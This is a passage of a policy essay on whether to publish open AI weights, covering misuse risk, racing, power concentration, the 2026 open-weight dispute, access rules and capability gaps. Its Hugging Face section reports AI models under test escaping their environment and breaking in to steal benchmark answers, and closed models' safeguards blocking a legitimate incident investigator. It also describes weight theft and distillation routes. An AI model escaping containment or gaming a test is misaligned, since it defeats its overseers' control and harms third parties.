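Another problem is that the baseline moves. If every developer may publish a model that is 5% more dangerous than the best open one, then after ten releases the best open model can be 63% more dangerous than the original (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although no single release broke the rule. Tse and colleagues recommend reviewing the accumulated change periodically. A developer could also assess what each new model adds to the tools of a fixed year, as OpenAI does with 2021.

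### Attackers and defenders

Defenders can download a model too, so a release that helps attackers might still make people safer overall. Seger and colleagues approach this through a set of questions that Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe had proposed for deciding whether publishing something helps attack or defence:

- Would attackers or defenders have got the knowledge anyway?
- Can they understand and use it?
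- How many extra people will work on defences?
- Does an effective fix exist?
- How easily does the fix reach everyone who needs it?

Publishing ordinary software is usually safer than withholding it, because attackers can often find the flaws anyway, a patch normally fixes them, and automatic updates deliver the patch. But nobody fully understands why AI models behave as they do, fixes tend to be partial, and people who have downloaded a model need not install them. Seger and colleagues tentatively conclude that publishing capable models favours attackers more than publishing software does.

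This argument is mainly about repairing the model, but often the software that the model attacks needs repair instead. Defenders have an advantage in repairing that software because they can see their own code and records. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that calls open models "defensive assets, not liabilities". Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models, since people who run their own models need chips.

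Project Glasswing's record suggests that defenders need faster repairs more than better tools for finding flaws. Maintainers of open-source software have fixed only a small share of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them, and an attacker needs only one that remains unfixed. While repairs are this slow, giving everyone a better tool for finding flaws would probably help attackers first. That could change once maintainers have cleared the backlog and use similar models to check new code before releasing it.

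### The break-in at Hugging Face

Both sides of the debate cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as evidence. An AI agent got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's security team needed AI to help reconstruct the incident from a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first tried leading closed models, identified by Fortune (2026) as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, through their APIs. The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and reported finishing in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the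 stolen credentials inside the company.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, which Willison explains is a benchmark of whether a model can turn a reported flaw into a working exploit. For the test, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse and switched off the usual filters. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a piece of software, used it to reach the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might store the benchmark's answers and broke in to get them.

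The incident is good evidence that open weights can help defenders in an emergency, but not that they help attackers, since the attacking models were closed and one was an unreleased OpenAI model. Withholding a model from the public would not have prevented this attack, though better containment inside the laboratory might have.

Hugging Face's experience gives less support to the case for publishing the most capable models. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models at hacking and was still good enough to read the log. Vetted access to a closed model with looser safeguards might also have worked if Hugging Face had arranged it beforehand, and OpenAI gave the company such access afterwards. But that would not have kept the data in-house, and a small firm may not think of applying until an attack has begun. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready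 in advance, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### Racing and secrecy

The arguments so far concern people who misuse a finished model, but openness could also affect how carefully laboratories build the next one. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what would happen if developers published their code and scientific ideas as quickly as possible. He thought the short-term effects would mostly be good, because more people could use the technology. He worried mainly about the final stage of a race to build AI much more capable than people.

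If every laboratory has the same methods, the leader's advantage shrinks. Bostrom imagines that making a system controllable takes six more months after everything else is finished. A laboratory that is nine months ahead can do that work and still be first. If openness has cut its lead to three months, it has to choose between skipping the work and letting a rival that may be less careful overtake it. It faces a similar choice if safety measures make a system slower or less capable, since only a laboratory with a comfortable lead can accept the handicap and stay ahead.

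A mathematical model supports the same conclusion. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) found that extra teams and greater hostility between them can increase the danger of a disaster, especially when success depends more on taking risks than on skill. It also reported a surprising result: the danger increases as teams learn more about one another's abilities, because a team that knows it is just behind has a strong reason to take risks. This is evidence against the idea that less secrecy alone would make a race safer.

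Bostrom favoured sharing safety methods and letting outsiders examine a project's plans and goals, neither of which requires publishing the model. He also accepted that openness makes it less likely that a small group will control the most powerful AI. He noted that faster progress matters more to anyone who cares mainly about people alive today, because almost 1% of the population dies each year.

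His argument applies less directly to weights than to methods. A rival that downloads a model can retrain it and learn something from its design, but still has to work out how to build a better one. The best open models also trail the best closed ones, so they mostly help the laboratories that are behind, though this still narrows the leaders' margin. OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests that a leader can pause for a few weeks without losing its lead, but no leading developer has tested whether it could do so for the six months in Bostrom's example.

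### What to do when the evidence is unclear

Seger and colleagues conclude that some future models will be so dangerous that developers should hold back their weights, at least for a while. They did not think the models of 2023 had reached that point. They also argue that developers can provide many of the benefits of openness in less risky ways, such as by letting outside auditors test a model before release and letting trusted researchers fine-tune it through a special API while the developer keeps the weights. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes something similar, with stricter conditions for more advanced models.

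*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues the opposing case that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that they cannot reduce more cheaply. Model safeguards are only one defence among many, since banks can block payments and laboratory suppliers can refuse orders. The commentary also warns that keeping open models behind the frontier would leave everyone dependent on a few companies.

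Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies took a similar position in July 2026, when they signed a letter supporting open-weight AI. Google and OpenAI joined them over the following weekend. Axios reported that Anthropic had not signed.

The commentary said that even the best models offered bad actors "only negligible advantages", but that stopped being true of hacking by April 2026 at the latest. Its argument is still strong for models with no known dangerous ability, because vague fears could otherwise justify withholding almost anything.

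The two positions overlap. Seger and colleagues want rigorous risk assessments before release, and AI Frontiers would accept outside evaluations and a written explanation of the decision to publish. They disagree about what a developer should do if the evaluations are inconclusive. Waiting is the better default when the possible harm is a pandemic, because the developer can still publish later. Publishing makes more sense when the worst likely result is more spam, as OpenAI feared with GPT-2.

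### Three numbers that decide the answer

An example with invented figures shows how easily the answer can change. A company has a model that is unusually good at hacking. It can publish the weights now, or give access only to vetted defenders until somebody else publishes an equivalent. A serious attack would cost $10 billion, and running the vetted programme costs $100 million. The gain from withholding is then

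months until an equivalent appears × (added chance of an attack per month × $10 billion − added defensive benefit per month) − $100 million

The added defensive benefit is the damage that defenders who cannot get vetted access would prevent if they had the weights. Each row after the first changes one number.

| Case | Added chance of a serious attack, per month | Added defensive benefit, per month | Months until an equivalent appears | Gain from withholding |
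|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | $40 million | 6 | $260 million |
| Misuse is less likely | 0.3% | $40 million | 6 | −$160 million |
| Open weights help defenders more | 1% | $90 million | 6 | −$40 million |
| An equivalent appears sooner | 1% | $40 million | 1 | −$40 million |

The company should withhold the model in the first case and publish it in the other three. The example leaves out ordinary benefits such as cheaper software, which would favour publishing, and the fixes that vetted defenders make before everyone gets the model, which would favour waiting.

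Researchers have measured only the third of these numbers reasonably well, and mainly for hacking. AISI found that leading open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, a gap it describes as preparation time for defenders. Even this number depends partly on developers' decisions. If each developer publishes its weights because it expects a rival to do so within weeks, an equivalent will appear within weeks.

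Nobody has measured how much releasing weights adds to the chance of serious misuse. Tests show what a model can do, but not how many people would use it to cause serious harm or how often they would succeed. The benefit to defenders is almost as uncertain. Hugging Face's experience is a single case, and most of the flaws counted in Anthropic's published figures came from closed models.

For biology, the first number may be impossible to measure in time. Suppose a release adds a one in 10,000 chance per month of a pandemic that would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million a month, the same as in the first row of the table, but such a pandemic would happen only about once in 800 years. A developer could therefore learn very little from years without an attack about whether publishing the weights had been safe.

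## Who gains power when models are withheld?

A developer that withholds a model can still use it, sell it to chosen customers and refuse it to others, which gives the developer power even if nobody ever misuses the model. OpenAI's founders fought over this in 2017. The industry argued about it in July 2026, after a Chinese company released a model almost as good as the best American ones and promised to publish the weights.

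### What the developer gains

The developer gets to use the model first. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI said that an unreleased version of Astra had produced major advances on ten open problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). OpenAI announced those results, but a company could use a private model to trade shares, design drugs or build its next model without telling anyone.

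The developer also chooses which customers get the model. Suppose two security firms bid to protect the same hospital, and only one has Mythos 5. That firm may find more flaws and win the contract even if its staff are no better. Axios noted that for decades security firms had got ahead mainly through talent, data and infrastructure.

A developer can also set rules for its competitors. According to WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic limits Fable 5's help with AI research and at first hid this limit, which restricts competitors that use Fable to build their own models.

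Publishing a model can also be a way to gain power. In October 2022 Altman emailed OpenAI's board to propose releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do this before a competitor did, to discourage similar releases and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". A start-up would struggle to raise money to build something that OpenAI gives away. Willison (2026) quotes the email, which came out in Musk's lawsuit.

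### Abilities that are safer in few hands

Some abilities are dangerous enough that it may still be better for fewer organisations to have them. Suppose each organisation with a certain model has a 0.1% chance per year of misusing it or letting somebody steal it. The chance of at least one failure in a year is then about 1% with ten organisations and 63% with 1,000 (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

This calculation assumes that every failure is equally bad, which is reasonable for a biological weapon but not for a seizure of power. If ten organisations have similar systems, the other nine can resist one that tries to dominate them, but nobody may be able to stop an organisation that has the only such system.

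The power a developer gains therefore depends on what it withholds. A company gains very little by blocking help with making viruses more dangerous, because few honest businesses need that help, but it gains an advantage over almost everyone if it keeps to itself a system that can do most jobs. Hacking ability is in between, since a company can use it to protect customers or to break into competitors' systems, and every intelligence agency is interested in it. This favours the newer practice of withholding particular abilities over OpenAI's original plan to withhold AGI as a whole.

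### Who would have controlled a reserved AGI?

OpenAI's plan would have kept AGI from Microsoft, but the licence did not require OpenAI to share the system with anyone else. This weakens the defence that the plan would have kept AGI from a single company. OpenAI's Charter committed it to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", and the nonprofit's board would have had to interpret that promise. The board had six members in November 2023, so four people could have decided what it meant.

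The founders had argued about a more extreme version of this problem in 2017, while planning a for-profit company. In an August email, Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk, told him that Brockman and Sutskever had one non-negotiable demand, an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. They would accept Musk's control for the first two or three years if the agreement guaranteed that it would then end. Musk replied that this was "very annoying" and that they should go and start a company. The Verge lists these emails among the trial exhibits.

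Money was less of an obstacle. In September Brockman and Sutskever proposed giving Musk 51.2% of the shares and themselves and Altman 11.01% each. Sutskever suggested giving Musk three board seats and the other three founders one each. Musk wanted to appoint four of seven directors, which would have let him make decisions alone rather than only block them. He said he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 members or more.

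Brockman and Sutskever objected that that plan gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he currently intended. They reminded him that he feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, and argued that it made no sense to create a structure in which Musk could become the dictator instead. They also asked whether AGI was really Altman's main goal and how it related to his political ambitions. Musk ended the discussion by refusing to keep funding OpenAI until they committed to stay.

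Musk had argued that Brockman and Sutskever's greatest power was their ability to leave OpenAI. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI it would matter more than any individual. Musk's argument gained support in 2023, when the board took Altman back after most of the staff threatened to leave. But OpenAI still needed its researchers then. A company with an AGI that could replace them would have much less to fear from a walkout, so Brockman and Sutskever were probably right about the case that worried them.

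The founders saw that good intentions were not enough, but none of these proposals gave anyone outside OpenAI a say, and neither did the 2019 licence. In October 2025, OpenAI gave Microsoft rights to post-AGI models, which slightly reduced the chance that one company would control AGI alone. But Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, so it was a weak check on the company.

### The open-weight dispute of July 2026

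Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on July 16, set off the dispute. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of website coding. Moonshot planned to publish the weights on July 27. The Trump administration reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open models.

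On July 24 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter against restrictions. It had 25 signatories at first and more than 270 by August 3, including Amazon and Google, both of which own stakes in Anthropic. The text, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), makes three main claims about power and safety:

- Open weights let many organisations compete, so the gains from AI do not end up "concentrated in a few hands".
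- Customers can keep their own data and avoid depending on one supplier.
- Closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure".

The signatories accepted that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They asked the government to fund computing and shared datasets, and to avoid "premature restrictions". They defended distillation as a normal technique but accepted that the law should deal with unlawful copying of closed models.

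NVIDIA said in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, its post launching the alliance, that blanket restrictions would concentrate "power, dependence and vulnerability in a few closed providers". Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument on July 28, presenting widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against control by a handful of companies and governments.

OpenAI's position was less clear. Before it signed the letter, a spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework to evaluate models quickly. The company did not explain how open models would fit into that framework. Brockman told reporters on July 23 that "having more models is a good thing" (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). *AI #179 Part 2*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes Altman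 as saying the following week that he was open to mandatory testing before release but that the "right version matters a lot".

Anthropic did not sign. On July 27 Amodei wrote that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and that models without dangerous abilities were a public good. He thought a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would be useless against criminals, who are seldom legitimate American businesses. He asked for three other measures (Anthropic, 2026):

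- no sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and a crackdown on smuggling
- action against distillation on an industrial scale
- mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed

Amodei's main fear was also concentrated power, but in the hands of governments. He worried that an authoritarian state would build the strongest AI and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Such a state might never publish its best model, so the openness of Kimi K3 was irrelevant to this fear.

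Amodei rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years. Both sides accepted that nobody can recall published weights, so their disagreement about safety was over these claims. Amodei wanted tests to settle the question for each model, which is more sensible than assuming the same answer for all of them.

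### Commercial interests and regulatory capture

Every major participant had a financial interest in its position.

| Company | Signed the letter? | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Yes | Sells chips to anyone who runs a model |
| Microsoft | Yes | Rents out computing for many models, but also owns part of OpenAI |
| Replit | Yes | Builds its service on other companies' models, so cheaper ones cut its costs |
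| OpenAI | Yes | Sells closed models, but wants to limit government control over releases |
| Anthropic | No | Sells closed models and loses business to free ones |

Nvidia has an interest in free models because they can leave companies more money to spend on computing. In a hypothetical example, a company spends $100,000 a year on a closed model, of which $60,000 is the developer's margin and $40,000 pays for computing. If it switches to a free model and keeps the same budget, it can spend the whole $100,000 on computing, much of it on Nvidia's chips.

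Open models are a real threat to closed developers. *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026) reports that in spring 2026, Chinese open-weight models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch between models. That figure overstates their share of the whole market, because OpenRouter attracts people who shop around. Meanwhile, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic had reached a valuation of $965 billion in May and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

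David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on technology, accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture". Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) explains that he meant Anthropic was using fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only it could easily follow. Anthropic's Dario Amodei admitted that a ban on Chinese models would shield American companies from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal".

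His opposition to the ban is good evidence against the charge, since the ban would have been the simplest way to protect Anthropic's sales. His proposed tests would also apply to Anthropic, and would exempt less capable models made by start-ups and universities. In June Anthropic had proposed letting the government block releases that failed independent tests, with fines based on worldwide revenue.

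A rule can apply to everyone and still favour closed models. If a regulator tests each model with the safeguards its users will actually face, a closed model could pass because of its filters, while an equally capable open model would fail because users can remove its filters. That may be the right result for a model that can help make a pandemic virus, but it would be hard to justify if the model's most dangerous ability is already available elsewhere. The effect on competition therefore depends more on the pass mark than on whether tests are mandatory.

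The request for action on distillation is the strongest evidence for Sacks's argument, because it would directly protect Anthropic's products. Anthropic had also paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* argued that it was hard for a company to object to others taking its outputs without permission after it had taken inputs that way. Such hypocrisy would be a good reason to let somebody without a stake write the rules, though it would not make Amodei wrong about China.

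OpenAI's Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argued that open weights are "inherently decelerationist" because companies will stop paying for enormous training runs if a free model soon matches the result. He suggested that eventually only governments might fund the most advanced models, which would concentrate power even more. Neil Chilson, a former US Federal Trade Commission official, replied that putting existing AI to use is progress too. Ball's prediction had not come true by late 2026, since OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing stronger models after Kimi K3.

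So far, American policy has given closed developers little protection. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that in August the government exempted American companies' open-weight models from its new review of frontier models. By mid-October it had not imposed a general ban on Chinese open-weight models either. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a mixture of procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American competitors.

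### What outside researchers lose

An API shows users only a model's inputs and outputs. Someone with the weights can also record the numbers the model computes in between, change some of them and see how the output changes. If changing one group of numbers makes a model stop flattering its users, that group probably helps produce the flattery. Interpretability research, the study of how models work internally, depends on experiments like this.

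| What a researcher wants to know | Ordinary API | Downloaded weights | Vetted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the model answers a set of questions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which internal calculations lead to an answer | No | Yes | If the developer exposes them |
| What the model can do after retraining | Only as far as the developer offers fine-tuning | Yes | If the developer allows it |
| Whether an experiment gives the same result in five years | Only if the developer keeps the model running | Yes | Only if the developer keeps the model running |
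| What was in the training data | No | Not directly | If the developer shares it |
| How well the company's filters and monitoring work | Partly | No | If the developer allows it |

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher who advised the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research". Weights are most useful for studying how models work in general. They are less useful to an auditor checking whether Claude is safe, because Claude may behave differently from any open model and much of its protection is outside the weights.

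Researchers who download a model also need enough hardware to study it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so a university needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load it. Many departments cannot afford this, and public computing of the kind the letter requested would help them more than another release.

Vetted access can restore much of what auditors lose when a model is withheld. A developer could let them run experiments on the model's internals without letting them copy the weights. But the developer then decides who gets access and what they may publish, as when Anthropic redacted METR's October study.

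The terms of access are also often vague. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, reports that some security researchers do not know what kind of access they have been given. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. Vetted access also does little for a student with an unusual idea and no reputation, who could download an open model and test the idea.

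### Countries that depend on American models

The US order of June 2026 cut off people all over the world, hurting foreign users who had no say in it. Italy's privacy regulator had already forced ChatGPT offline for about four weeks in 2023, though only in Italy. This means Gartner, a research firm quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), was not quite right to call the US order the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using.

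America's allies responded cautiously. The European Commission said on July 1 that it wanted to step up talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos, and that it could use GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. It added that its laws were "not up for negotiation". Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted trusted partners to help design the controls instead of having them imposed. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, said governments would work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't". Axios collected these statements in *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

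RUSI describes several attempts to develop alternatives to withheld models. A group of British companies, including BAE Systems, plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. An open model offers good protection against losing access because no foreign government can switch off a downloaded copy.

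Open weights give a country much more freedom than an API does, but they do not make it independent. The country still needs chips, most of which come from American designers, and it relies on Moonshot or Alibaba to publish the next version too. Publishing countries understand that this reliance gives them influence. In August 2025 OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* argued that powerful American open models would give "swing states" a reason to build on "democratic AI".

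American companies may be losing control of access too. In July, CNBC reported that the White House would use a programme called Gold Eagle to decide which companies get access to new frontier models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for their lists of partners. The White House disputed this, and an official told CNBC that companies take part voluntarily and do not need its approval to release a model. Earlier that month, an official had also denied that OpenAI needed clearance to release GPT-5.6, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). These denials may be legally correct, but after what happened to Fable 5, companies will find it hard to refuse a government request.

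### What a fair access procedure would need

If some models have to stay restricted, the people who decide on access should at least have to justify their decisions. RUSI asks who sets access levels, by what published criteria, and what people can do if they end up "on the wrong side of the line".

Published criteria would let a small hospital find out whether it qualifies for access without lobbying anyone. The criteria can leave out details that would help an impostor. A written reason for each refusal, if specific enough, would also let the applicant correct a mistake.

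Applicants also need a fast appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. The public got GPT-5.6 and most of Mythos Preview's abilities within nine weeks, so a three-month appeal would have come too late in either case. Finally, an outside body should review a sample of decisions, and every decision in which the applicant competes with the developer, so that a company that sells security tools does not have the final say on whether a rival security firm gets its best model.

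The table compares current arrangements. The EU's powers concern a regulator's access to models rather than customers' access, but they are an example of a more accountable procedure.

| Arrangement | Published criteria | Reasons | Appeal | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes for security professionals | In outline | No general duty announced | None announced | None announced |
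| US review of new models before release | No; the threshold is classified | Not public | None announced | None announced |
| US export order of June 2026 | None specific to AI models | Few details given | Limited | Limited, because export law restricts court challenges |
| EU AI Act, requests to evaluate a model | Yes, in the Act | Required | EU courts | EU courts |

The EU does best because its powers come from a public law, although the Act says little about how much access is enough. The American review does worst on openness, since in August the White House had no plans to publish its framework. The Next Web (2026) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has complained that companies must negotiate case by case without clear rules.

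The companies could improve their own programmes without waiting for a law. A security firm that Anthropic turns down could reasonably ask for the fair process that Anthropic wanted from the government in June.

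## How long a withheld capability stays exclusive

A fair procedure for deciding who gets a restricted model matters only while that model can do something that downloadable models cannot. For the hacking ability that Anthropic withheld in April 2026, that period seems to have lasted about seven months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's newest model did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4, which was 211 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

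The comparison was with Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, so the seven-month figure holds only if Mythos Preview was no better than Mythos 5. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Anthropic still vets everyone who wants to use Mythos 5's full hacking ability, but criminals can now download a model that did about as well on these tests.

### How an ability spreads

A rival can develop the same ability without copying anything. Z.ai reported in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and that all the improvement came from post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Z.ai wrote that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". The score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits for real flaws, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. Hacking draws heavily on general programming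 skill, so a company that trains a model hard on programming may also make it good at hacking without intending to.

Distillation, or training on the answers of another firm's model, is quicker. Collecting 16 million answers of 2,000 tokens each, or 32 billion tokens in total, would cost a company $1.6 million at $50 per million tokens. But those tokens are only about 0.2% of the 15 trillion that a large model might be trained on in its main training run, so distillation works best for a company that already has a good model and wants to add particular skills.

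Someone who steals a model's weights gets its full capability at once and can remove its safeguards. A model with 753 billion parameters, the size of GLM-5.3, takes up about 753 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 100 minutes. If the developer limits traffic leaving the servers that store the model to one megabit per second, copying takes about 70 days, and security staff have a much better chance of noticing. Models can also leak through licensed partners. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked a version of a Mistral model that the customer had received under licence.

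Researchers also take their knowledge of methods with them when they change jobs, and California, where many of the leading laboratories are, does not enforce most agreements not to join a competitor. Meta hired researchers from OpenAI and other rivals for the laboratory it set up in mid-2025. In April 2026 the laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, scored 155.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many tests into one number. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, scored 155.3. Meta had also bought a huge amount of computing power, so the hiring explains only part of this result. Some people take documents too. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers.

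Even without any of this, training a model to a given level of ability takes less computation over time. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. DeepSeek-V3, an open model published 21 months later, scored higher with less than a sixth as many. Running a model of a given ability also takes less hardware over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that a model small enough for a consumer graphics chip matches the best models from a year earlier or less.

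A developer can reduce theft and distillation and do a little about staff moves, but it can do almost nothing about rediscovery or falling costs, so no amount of security will keep a capability exclusive permanently.

### The dispute over copying

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. The same month OpenAI told a congressional committee that people linked to DeepSeek had found ways round its access restrictions. The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters' questions about Anthropic's claims.

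DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in September 2025, when Nature published the company's paper on its R1 model. DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They accepted that their base model had been trained on web pages that might contain OpenAI's output, which is true of almost any model trained on the recent internet.

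Anthropic can see its own logs, so its description of the traffic is probably right, though outsiders cannot check who was behind the accounts. It is much harder to say how much the copying helped. DeepSeek's share was about 1% of the total, which can hardly explain a leading open model. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* discusses how such a small model could match the public American ones. The simplest explanation it gives is that Z.ai is very good at its work and has been building this line of models since 2021. But post-training can include training on another model's answers, so Z.ai's account of where its gains came from does not rule out distillation.

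### Measuring the gap

The AI researcher Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as well on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by December 3, because nobody had published a better open model in the meantime. The figure therefore depends on the day of measurement and is smallest just after a big open release. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

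Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging the gap over every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, which gives four months. But its test for catching up is lenient. It recalculates the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average gap is six months.

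The gap shows little sign of closing. Epoch's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. In June 2026, *Prediction*, by the AI company Doubleword, extended the trend on one benchmark and projected that the gap would vanish around December 3, 2026. Doubleword did not believe the forecast, because the gap across 18 benchmarks averaged just under five months and was not shrinking. When that date arrived, Raschka measured the gap at 93 days.

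Most of these figures are probably too low. Developers can train for tests whose questions are public, and developers of open models seem to do so more. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions.

The measurements also leave out closed developers' unreleased models, which matter most here. Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview on February 24, more than eight months before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

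Test scores can also mislead about usefulness. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement about it in January 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming jobs that made Anthropic its money. If so, open models have gained more in practice than an unchanged gap in months would suggest.

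### Which abilities spread fastest

Several groups have measured particular skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on how long a task a model can complete. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an Epoch index of only hacking tests. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, compared GLM-5.2 with older American models.

| Ability | Gap | Measured by |
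|---|---|---|
| General, highest-scoring open model | 3 months | Raschka, December 2026 |
| General, average | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter count | Epoch AI, January–May 2026 |
| General, GLM-5.2 only | About 6 months | CAISI, July 2026 |
| Length of task | 4.4 months | Mozilla, September 2026 |
| Short hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
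| Long simulated attacks, new networks | About 5 months | AISI, December 2026 |
| Hacking, combined index | 6–7 months | Barry, October 2026 |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI, September 2026 |

It is unclear whether hacking ability spreads faster or slower than general ability. Epoch's figures suggest that it spreads more slowly. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which matched a four-month-old model at hacking and a six-month-old one overall. The two organisations used different tests, and CAISI tested only one model.

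By August, open models had nearly caught up at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that, by Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But CyberGym no longer separates models well, since all eight in Z.ai's comparison scored between 77% and 85%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, well below Fable 5's 78.0. It also completed 130 tasks on ExploitGym, against 247 for Fable 5, although noze's *GLM-5.3* points out that Z.ai did not list Fable among the models it had tested there itself. Skill at writing exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for withholding Mythos Preview.

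The ability to carry out long attacks also seems to spread more slowly than the ability to do short tasks. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks to test models on. It also cannot tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep to a plan.

Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates the gap would close in about 11 months. But in METR's November figures, the doubling time for the leading models is 3.6 months, so closed developers have probably sped up as well.

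### How much time defenders get

A restricted period before general sale can give defenders more time than the gap alone. How much more depends on how the capability spreads.

Suppose an open developer needs five months to match a new closed model, and the closed developer offers the model only to vetted defenders for two months before selling a version with safeguards. If the open developer works independently, its five months start when the closed model is ready, so defenders have five months before an open model matches it, with or without the restriction. If the open developer needs to train on the closed model's answers, it can't start until the general sale, and defenders have seven months.

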